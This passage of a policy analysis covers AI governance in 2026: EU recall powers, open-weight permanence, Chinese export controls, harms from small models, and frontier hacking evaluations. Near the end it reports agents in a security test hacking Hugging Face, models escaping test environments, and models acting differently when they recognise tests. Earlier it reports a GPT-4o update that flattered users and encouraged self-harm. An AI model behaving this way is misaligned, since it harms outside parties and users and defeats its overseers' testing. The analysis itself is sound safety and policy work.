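European law explicitly gives officials the power that Commerce had to infer. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

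This is closer to what Anthropic asked for in June, which was for governments to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. A European withdrawal would also be easier to limit, because the Commission is responsible for a market rather than for people of a particular nationality, and providers already restrict their services by country. A company could switch a model off in Europe and leave it running elsewhere, although some users would disguise their location.

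Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models released before August 2025. These include DeepSeek's updated R1, released in May 2025. By August 2027, people will have had copies of its weights for more than two years.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems in general. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The provider of a hosted model can do all of this from its own servers. A developer that has published weights can take down its own download page, which is a kind of withdrawal, but it cannot disable copies that others have already downloaded. The Commission can fine the developer for refusing to act, but a fine would not make it possible to recall those copies.

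### What remains after weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

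A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but people who have the old version don't have to install it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with their copies. The *International AI Safety Report* reaches the same conclusions and adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace.

Many people use open-weight models through a cloud service, however, and that gives somebody a measure of control again. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to models on other companies' servers. The possible responses to a dangerous model therefore depend on where it runs:

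| What a developer or regulator may want to do | Model on its developer's servers | Open weights on a cloud service | Open weights on a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new users | Yes, at once | Yes, one service at a time | Partly, by removing download pages |
| Stop existing users | Yes, at once | Yes, one service at a time | No |
| Replace it with a safer version | Yes, for everyone | If the service agrees | Only if the user chooses to |
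| See how people use it | Yes | The service can | No |

The permanence of released weights also has benefits. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with letting independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. A hospital or small company that keeps its own copy will not lose the model if the US government orders its withdrawal. Much of the value users place on open weights exists because nobody can take them back, so giving a government an effective way to recall them would reduce that value.

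Released weights cannot be recalled, so developers have to build in protections before release. Casper and colleagues describe several methods, none of them reliable yet. One is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which took one team less than 1 per cent of the computing that the later training needed. Filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics that could help someone make a biological weapon, although another team found it ineffective on gpt-oss. It is less clear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Developers can also train models to resist later tampering, but this only makes harmful changes harder, because enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard.

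Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first, watches how people use the model, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming happens. The developer can still withdraw the model completely, much as in the June shutdown, until it publishes the weights.

### What removal from download sites can still do

Download sites can still limit access to a model after its weights are published. *Responsibility follows control* explains that a model repository decides what information to show about a model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files, and what access restrictions to offer or enforce. The repository can therefore remove a file or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. Casper and colleagues think that ending distribution can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies remain in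 use.

The speed of removal matters because a popular model with 3 million downloads a month is downloaded about 100,000 times a day. Some of these downloads are repeats by the same users or by automated systems, but many copies would still have spread before a removal on the second day.

File size slows copying only a little. At 100 megabits a second, a 15 GB model downloads in 20 minutes and a 375 GB one in a little over eight hours. Replacing a major site would be harder. If gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 GB at 4 bits per weight, 3 million complete downloads a month would total 180 million GB, far more than a hobbyist's server could supply. People can share the load by passing pieces of the file to each other, as they do with pirated films. Removal would therefore deter casual users more than anyone determined to get the model, such as the six people running the bank fraud, who need only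 one copy.

Modified versions make released weights harder to recall. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and are the basis for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. A site that removed an original Qwen model would have to decide what to do about every model built from it, including those whose authors had not named their source.

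An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews would have no force without a ban on models that fail them. It quotes an objection from the reporter Tony Peng, who expects weights to spread worldwide within minutes and an American ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The author compares Peng's objection to the gun lobby's claim that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them.

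How much a recall of released weights achieves depends on how much of the harm comes from people who would comply. A ban on downloads and commercial hosting would probably stop a hospital from using a model that gives dangerous advice, because the hospital wants to obey the law. It would also stop a business from building the model into a product sold to thousands of customers. A criminal who already has the file could keep using it, and would lose only convenience and access to commercial hosts.

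### Where export controls can still act

Khawam, writing in Lawfare, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at chokepoints where somebody still has control. An article in Just Security accepts that export controls can buy time and make it harder for an adversary to reach the frontier. It does not accept that they can decide who leads in AI when open-weight releases and developer communities spread progress across every continent.

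The events of 2026 suggest where some of these chokepoints are. A provider can refuse to serve an account that is distilling its model, and a chip seller can refuse to sell to a large data centre. The decision to publish a model's weights is the last single decision that affects every future copy. American export law has mostly not regulated that decision, and even the abandoned January 2025 rule on model weights exempted published ones.

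China has now proposed to control publication. In July 2026, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, its Ministry of Commerce was reportedly discussing tighter controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, possibly including limits on sending model weights abroad. On 16 October the ministry released a draft list of 40 additions to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. ChinaTalk (2026) analyses the parts on AI, under which a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a leading model or the private technology behind it, such as source code and training methods. A model counts as leading if it meets any one of three tests:

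- **Training compute of at least 10^26 operations.** No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth as much.
- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models since mid-2024 are above this level, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Developers could avoid the test by building slightly smaller models.
- **A place in the global top ten.** Rankings can cover overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety or training efficiency. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree.

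The third test is the broadest, because a small model could qualify by ranking in the top ten on a single measure. A model could also meet the test one month and not the next as competitors' rankings change, so developers could find it hard to know in advance whether they need a licence.

The draft fits sales between companies better than free publication. An exporter seeking permission normally identifies the recipient and the intended use, but anyone may download an open-weight model for any purpose. A licence to publish would therefore cover everybody, and officials could not exclude a dangerous user. However, the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open publication.

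The ministry allowed a month for comments, until mid-November, before the changes could become final. Meanwhile, exporters have had to register before transferring ownership of the listed technologies abroad, licensing them to foreigners or putting them under foreign control. The registration rule took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue takes effect, including to exports already under way. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision with such an interim system, and thinks officials want better information before they decide what to license.

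Even in its strictest form, the proposal could only stop future releases. The ministry confirmed in a published explanation that the restriction does not cover technology already public through open weights or scientific literature. Kimi K3 would exceed the size limit, but people who have its weights can keep using them. The rule would also not bind American developers, so OpenAI, for example, could keep publishing its own models.

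The ministry may have aims other than preventing misuse. ChinaTalk places the controls on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property, so officials might refuse a licence for a commercially valuable model and approve one that was more useful to criminals. A refusal would still affect people outside China, since Chinese companies have published the strongest open-weight models of 2026. If those companies had to keep their next models closed, downloadable models would probably fall further behind closed ones until a developer elsewhere published a model as good as theirs.

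ChinaTalk also sees an incentive for companies to rush out new models before the rule becomes final. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, with a planned 3 trillion parameters, would exceed the size limit. Z.ai would need a licence to publish the weights once the new catalogue took effect, but any weights it published before then would remain available indefinitely.

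## Harms that small or older models are enough to cause

Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, so it matters how much harm those models can do as they are. The first section's test asks whether a harm still needs a capability that is not yet public, more computing power than anyone can obtain unnoticed, a provider able to refuse, or further new models. For six harms that already occur, the answers look like this:

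| Harm | Continues with today's models? | What the provider of a hosted model can do | What newer models add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery | Yes | Refuse, though many offenders use downloaded models | More realism, video and sound |
| Fraud by text or cloned voice | Yes | Close accounts, until the fraudster downloads a model | Longer, more convincing conversations |
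| Political persuasion | Yes | Look for campaigns on its service | A somewhat larger effect per conversation |
| Biased automated decisions | Yes | Correct the system for every customer | Little, if the data and the goal stay the same |
| Chatbots that encourage self-harm or delusion | Yes | Replace the model for every user | Improvement or deterioration, depending on training |
| Job loss among young workers | Probably | Little, because the use is lawful | Probably more tasks that AI can do |

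AI that has already been released can cause all six harms. Chip controls could affect job loss, because many employers buy AI from large hosted services, but they have little effect on the other five at the scale those harms occur now.

### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied how easily people can get tools for making deepfakes by searching Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022. About 80 per cent were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing model a new subject without changing its original weights. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Not all the targets were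 famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of the open-weight image model families Stable Diffusion and Flux hosted on Civitai and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those people were women.

According to the uploaders and online tutorials, making such a model takes as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes. A gaming card of that size performs at most about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, so the job takes no more than about 7 × 10^16 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the European threshold of 10^25.

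The study measures the supply of tools better than it measures abuse. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they could not check how realistic or sexual the results were and instead inferred each model's purpose from its labels. About 15 per cent of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1 per cent carried "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags out, but some of the models may also have had harmless uses. The search missed anything shared privately.

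The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of such abuse, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF analysts found 6,310 illegal AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, about 40 per cent more than in all of 2025.

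The growth has been less steady than these figures suggest. Subtracting videos from the IWF's totals leaves about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025, so still images fell by about a third before they rose again. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and that some offenders may have switched to video after several open video models came out in 2025. The counts show that this material is plentiful and becoming more realistic, but they are a poor guide to how fast total production is growing. AI still accounts for a small share of all the abuse material the IWF handles.

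Reports from children have also risen. Report Remove, a British service that helps people under 18 get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (CADE, *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 2026). Some of these fakes may not involve AI.

Offenders who make child abuse imagery prefer models they can run themselves. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as their "tool of choice" because these work offline and without moderation. Some dark-web forums ban users who try to make the material with hosted services, since members fear that the company could identify them. Open-source models are good enough for these offenders' purposes. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 specialised models on a single forum.

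The IWF's accounts differ on how much skill it takes to make AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *Harm without limits* warns that single applications can now produce it with very little effort. According to the IWF's 2025 data page, many of the images its analysts see are made with powerful hardware and methods that take months to master. Both accounts can be true if only the most convincing material still takes skill.

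New open models have nevertheless made the problem larger. Uploads of models of celebrities to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44 per cent of the Flux LoRAs that Hawkins and colleagues examined on the site depicted identifiable people.

Video appears to be following the same course. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted how often each of ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in searches of Reddit forums and Civitai. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40 per cent of the results in sexual forums and 16 per cent in general ones. On Civitai, however, it accounted for more than 90 per cent of both sexual and ordinary videos, so its lead there mostly reflects its general popularity. The researchers also had to assume that people use the same models to depict real people without consent as they use for sexual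 videos in general.

If developers stopped releasing open models today, offenders could keep making images and short videos of today's quality, but they would have to wait for the more realistic video and sound that the next models would probably bring.

### Fraud and political persuasion

Official figures show large losses to fraud but give little indication of AI's role in them. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published a total of $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, a third more than the year before. The US Federal Trade Commission, also in 2025, published a total of $12.5 billion in fraud losses reported by consumers for 2024, including about $2.95 billion lost to impostors. The two totals may overlap.

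Neither total separates out the cases that involved AI. Victims seldom know whether a person or a model wrote a message, or whether a familiar voice on the phone was cloned or just well imitated. Impostors like those who defrauded Ubiquiti were also committing email fraud years before language models could write convincing messages. The totals therefore set only an upper limit on AI's share of reported losses. Puri's simulation is better evidence of what a fraud requires, and it suggests that small models on old chips can produce the messages and the voices.

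In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far their opinions moved. Ten times more training compute raised the effect by about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model specifically to persuade raised it by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. After persuasion training, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger hosted model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

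*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This comparison with people does not show how much more persuasive newer models are than older ones. The 2025 experiments suggest that model size adds a few points, and that much of the remaining gain comes from training and instructions that people can apply to a downloaded model. It is less clear whether a small model trained this way could also beat champion debaters.

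Experiments may also overstate what a campaign can achieve, because participants agree to talk to the model, while a campaign has to get voters' attention first. Access to accounts and advertising probably limits most campaigns more than model quality does.

### Harms without a malicious user

Ordinary uses of AI can also cause harm, and biased decisions often involve systems much simpler than a language model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients got lower scores. The researchers calculated that removing the bias would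 raise the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent of the total.

The researchers then worked with the program's developer to predict a combination of health and costs, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. A limit on training compute would not have helped, because predicting costs from insurance records takes little computing. A bigger model trained to predict costs would probably have learned the same pattern. A developer can correct such a product for all its customers, whereas a hospital that builds its own system has to find the fault itself.

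Chatbots can harm people who come to them for company or advice, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These are estimates of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, not of whether it caused or worsened their distress.

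OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. It could release the update to every user without anyone outside the company agreeing with that measurement. Companion chatbots that people run at home would not get such an update automatically. Newer models do not reliably reduce the harm either, since OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and restored an older version.

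Young workers may lose jobs to AI even if nobody misuses it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to compare employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19 per cent, though they found no widespread displacement. Their method accounts for shocks that affect a whole company, but changes in particular occupations that are unrelated to AI may explain part of the gap.

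Employers are still adopting existing models, so the gap could widen even if no new ones appeared. Newer models can complete longer tasks and would probably affect more jobs. Limits on new training seem more likely to slow job loss than any of the other five harms, but they would also delay whatever benefits employers and customers get from better models.

### Laws and rules that act on these harms

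Most laws against sexual deepfakes apply regardless of which model made them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This rule helps even when the image came from a downloaded model, but the victim has to find it first, and copies may remain in private groups.

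An amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, too recently to judge its effect. The Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it is mainly useful against companies that offer the tools. Prosecuting individuals who make images at home is left to national criminal law. The IWF notes that AI-made child abuse imagery is not illegal in every member state, and that a proposed directive would change this.

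According to Free Press Journal, Britain has also made it illegal to adapt a model to create child abuse imagery or to distribute such a model, and developing one can lead to five years in prison. Police can therefore act when they find a specialised model, even if they find no images made with it. IWF reported in March that no US federal law explicitly made such generators a crime, and that one American court had found that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made material.

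Platforms can make deepfake models harder to find. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicts, and Hawkins and colleagues classed about 4 per cent of the model variants they checked there as deepfake models. On Civitai, whose policy was less clear, the figure was 18 per cent. The comparison is rough because the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs and the sites attract different users.

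In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban models that depict real people. Kamachee and colleagues found a separate site that archives material from Civitai to get around its moderation, so the ban probably made such models less visible without eliminating them. App stores have similar influence over hosted services. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove xAI's Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. Advertising is another point of control, since people told the IWF that they had reached abusive chatbot sites through ads on mainstream social media.

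Payment rules can also reduce fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This gives banks a reason to delay suspicious payments, whether a person or a model wrote the scam message.

Liability can make companies fix products that harm people even when no user is malicious. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to continue her lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Anti-discrimination law can also hold an employer or lender responsible for a biased decision, whatever software it used. Both apply only when there is an identifiable organisation to sue. These rules don't cover job loss, because an employer usually breaks no law by hiring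 fewer beginners.

### Whether earlier upstream controls could have prevented them

Supporters of upstream controls can reply that these harms show what happens when governments act too late. The history of image generators allows a partial test of this claim. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted model in April 2022. The company had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it checked users' requests and the finished pictures. Some researchers got past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

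Four months later, the British company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. It had trained the model on poorly filtered web images, some of which showed child abuse. Users could easily switch off the safety filter. Within months, online communities had formed to make sexual images of people without their consent.

The contrast between Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 suggests that decisions about data and release made a difference. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because people who had Stable Diffusion had little reason to try to get around DALL-E 2's safeguards. Programs that fabricate nude images, such as DeepNude, also existed before either model. Stricter rules in 2022 would therefore probably have kept these tools cruder and harder to use for a while.

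A compute threshold would not have produced that result. Stable Diffusion's model card gives its training time as 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, that is about 5 × 10^22 operations, or 1/200 of the European threshold. Chip export rules would not have stopped Stability AI, a British company, from buying or renting the chips. Only a rule about training data or publishing weights would have applied to what it did.

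Researchers disagree about how much such a rule could achieve. Hawkins and colleagues expect better filtering to have limited effect, because users can easily fine-tune a model after downloading it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that making misuse harder still reduces it, even if determined users get past the safeguards. Casper and colleagues review evidence on language models, which suggests that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for simple behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. A sexual image generator is different from both, so this evidence does little to resolve the disagreement.

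Any rule would also have needed wide international support, because one developer that ignored it could have supplied users everywhere. Stable Diffusion came from a British company, Flux from a German one and Wan from a Chinese one.

The case for earlier limits is weaker for the other harms. The small model in the 2025 persuasion experiments was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which took about 1.46 million H100 hours to train. On the same assumption about chip speed, that is about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the European threshold. The 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft treaty would have covered it, along with dozens of other models. A limit that kept it from being published would also have blocked most of today's useful language models, and campaigners could still have used smaller ones.

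## Harms that depend on the most capable models

Some harms may require more capable models than the ones people have already downloaded. Breaking into a well-protected company network is one example, and helping an untrained person make a biological weapon may be another. As long as such a harm requires a capability that is not yet public, limits on training and release can postpone it. Those limits may also matter for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, because an agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

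### Attacks on simulated company networks

The best evidence concerns hacking, because AISI has tested successive models on the same simulated networks. One test is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 stalled. Each model starts with access to part of a company's network and tries to take over the rest, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, and the best until then, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 of its 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level exercises, short tests of a single hacking skill that no model could complete before April 2025.

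The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems that no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference between three successes and six, but the first completion of Cooling Tower suggests that the newer Mythos Preview was better. A government that had judged the model on its April results would have underestimated it by May, although Anthropic had not released a new model.

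These simulated networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder ones with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate zones for office, management and research systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI did not plant a route through the network, and the models had to take administrative control of the research zone without any login details.

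Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

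A configuration mistake made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models contact internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main protections because it worked badly inside the simulation, and no security team was monitoring the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

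The mistake gave all three models the same advantage, so it cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar improvement on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. The difficulty labels are a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

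### What an attacker needs besides the model

An attack of this kind needs little computing power. A run of Zero Energy cost $168, and AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' listed prices. A gang that attacked 10,000 companies at $168 each would spend about $1.7 million, and a provider would be more likely to notice usage on that scale. Limits on chips could therefore slow a very large campaign but not a single intrusion.

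As long as only hosted models are good enough, attackers must go through a provider. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its tests, but ordinary customers have to get past them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through. OpenAI wrote the tests, and real attackers may find better tricks, but each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account and apply the stricter rules it uses for accounts it considers risky.

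Hacking also differs from making fake images because defenders can fix the flaws an older model can find. Haigh advised organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days. If they did, attackers would keep needing newer models, and a limit on training would still matter. But many organisations take much longer, so older models remain useful against them.

### Help with biological weapons

For biological weapons, it is less clear that any model yet provides the missing capability. AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed experts with a doctorate or equivalent experience, who averaged 38 per cent on its biology test questions. But it adds that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory.

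Models seem to help people plan. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus than those who used only the internet. Carrying out such a plan takes practical skills, and the evidence that models help with those is weaker.

Hong and colleagues published the main trial in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with the help of language models or with the internet alone. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages represent four people and five people.

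The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. By a standard calculation, the result is consistent with anything from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of six, and a gain of six would almost double the success rate. People with access to models seemed to do somewhat better on individual steps, but that estimate was also too uncertain to rule out no gain.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers. It cannot show whether later models would, and the hacking results illustrate how much can change in a few months. It also cannot show how much a model would help someone with years of laboratory training.

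Developers have to make their own judgements in the meantime. Most large companies now publish safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as if-then commitments and notes that nearly all of them cover both hacking and biological weapons. A company may restrict a model to verified customers at one threshold and withhold it from the public at a higher one. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability.

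The judgements have become harder to make with confidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". In its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

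These are a company's judgements about its own product, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A threshold policy therefore depends on what a company does when it is unsure. Extra safeguards are a reasonable response for a hosted model, because the company can tighten them later, but they offer much less assurance for an open-weight model.

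### Biological design tools

Biosecurity researchers worry about biological design tools as well as language models. These tools learn from protein structures or genetic sequences, and they predict how a molecule will fold or propose new molecules with chosen properties. Researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but in principle someone could use them to make a toxin or pathogen more harmful.

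These tools need much less training compute than a frontier language model because they learn one narrow subject from much less data. AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. On the assumptions in the first section, a run of 10^23 operations would take about 94,000 chip-hours and cost around $520,000, so 128 H100 chips could finish it in a month. A run of that size is a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of California's. The 128 chips have about a sixth of the computing power that triggers the American rule on remote access.

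A lower threshold would not solve the problem in Europe by itself, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold covered smaller biological models without burdening every company that trained a modest chatbot, though AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

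Regulators could instead regulate models by the data they were trained on, whatever the size of the training run. Such rules would need a list of dangerous data, and officials would have trouble finding small developers. The rules also could not reach tools that researchers have already published.

Someone with a computer design for a weapon would still have to make the molecule, test it and produce enough of it. If an unskilled user needed a frontier language model to do that work, limits on the language model would still reach the harm, even though no threshold covered the design tool. Those limits might not reach the harm if the user was already a skilled biologist.

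### Agents that attacked outside systems during tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, with no criminal involved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists this among several recent incidents in which AI systems with instructions only to complete a security evaluation took unauthorised hacking actions, some of them against real outside targets. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had escaped from test environments.

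Because the Hugging Face attack took place during the developer's own testing, rules on release would have come too late to prevent it. Most of the other upstream controls in use would also have missed it:

- **Chip export rules** restrict foreign buyers, and OpenAI is an American company.
- **Training-compute thresholds** do not give officials control over each test.
- **Incident reporting**, which California requires, can prevent a second incident but not the first.

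The draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team might have prevented the attack by banning training runs above 10^24 operations. The ban would also have prevented every useful model of similar size, including those that defenders use to find flaws.

A much narrower rule could have worked by requiring developers to cut test environments off from the internet, monitor what agents send out, and have someone ready to stop them. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Such a rule is an upstream control because it acts before a model reaches its users, but it depends on how carefully a company runs its tests rather than how many operations it uses.

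Developers can also test for unauthorised behaviour without giving an agent real systems to attack. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it using a second model to simulate everything the agent touched. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in this simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the test measured what the model would attempt rather than what a customer would see.

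A similar test before July might have warned OpenAI, but it could also have falsely reassured the company. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so an agent may behave better in a test it recognises as a simulation. Good isolation protects outsiders even if the developer has misjudged the agent. Isolation matters more as governments ask for more testing, because a test of hacking ability deliberately encourages a model to attack something.

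### The training pauses of August and September

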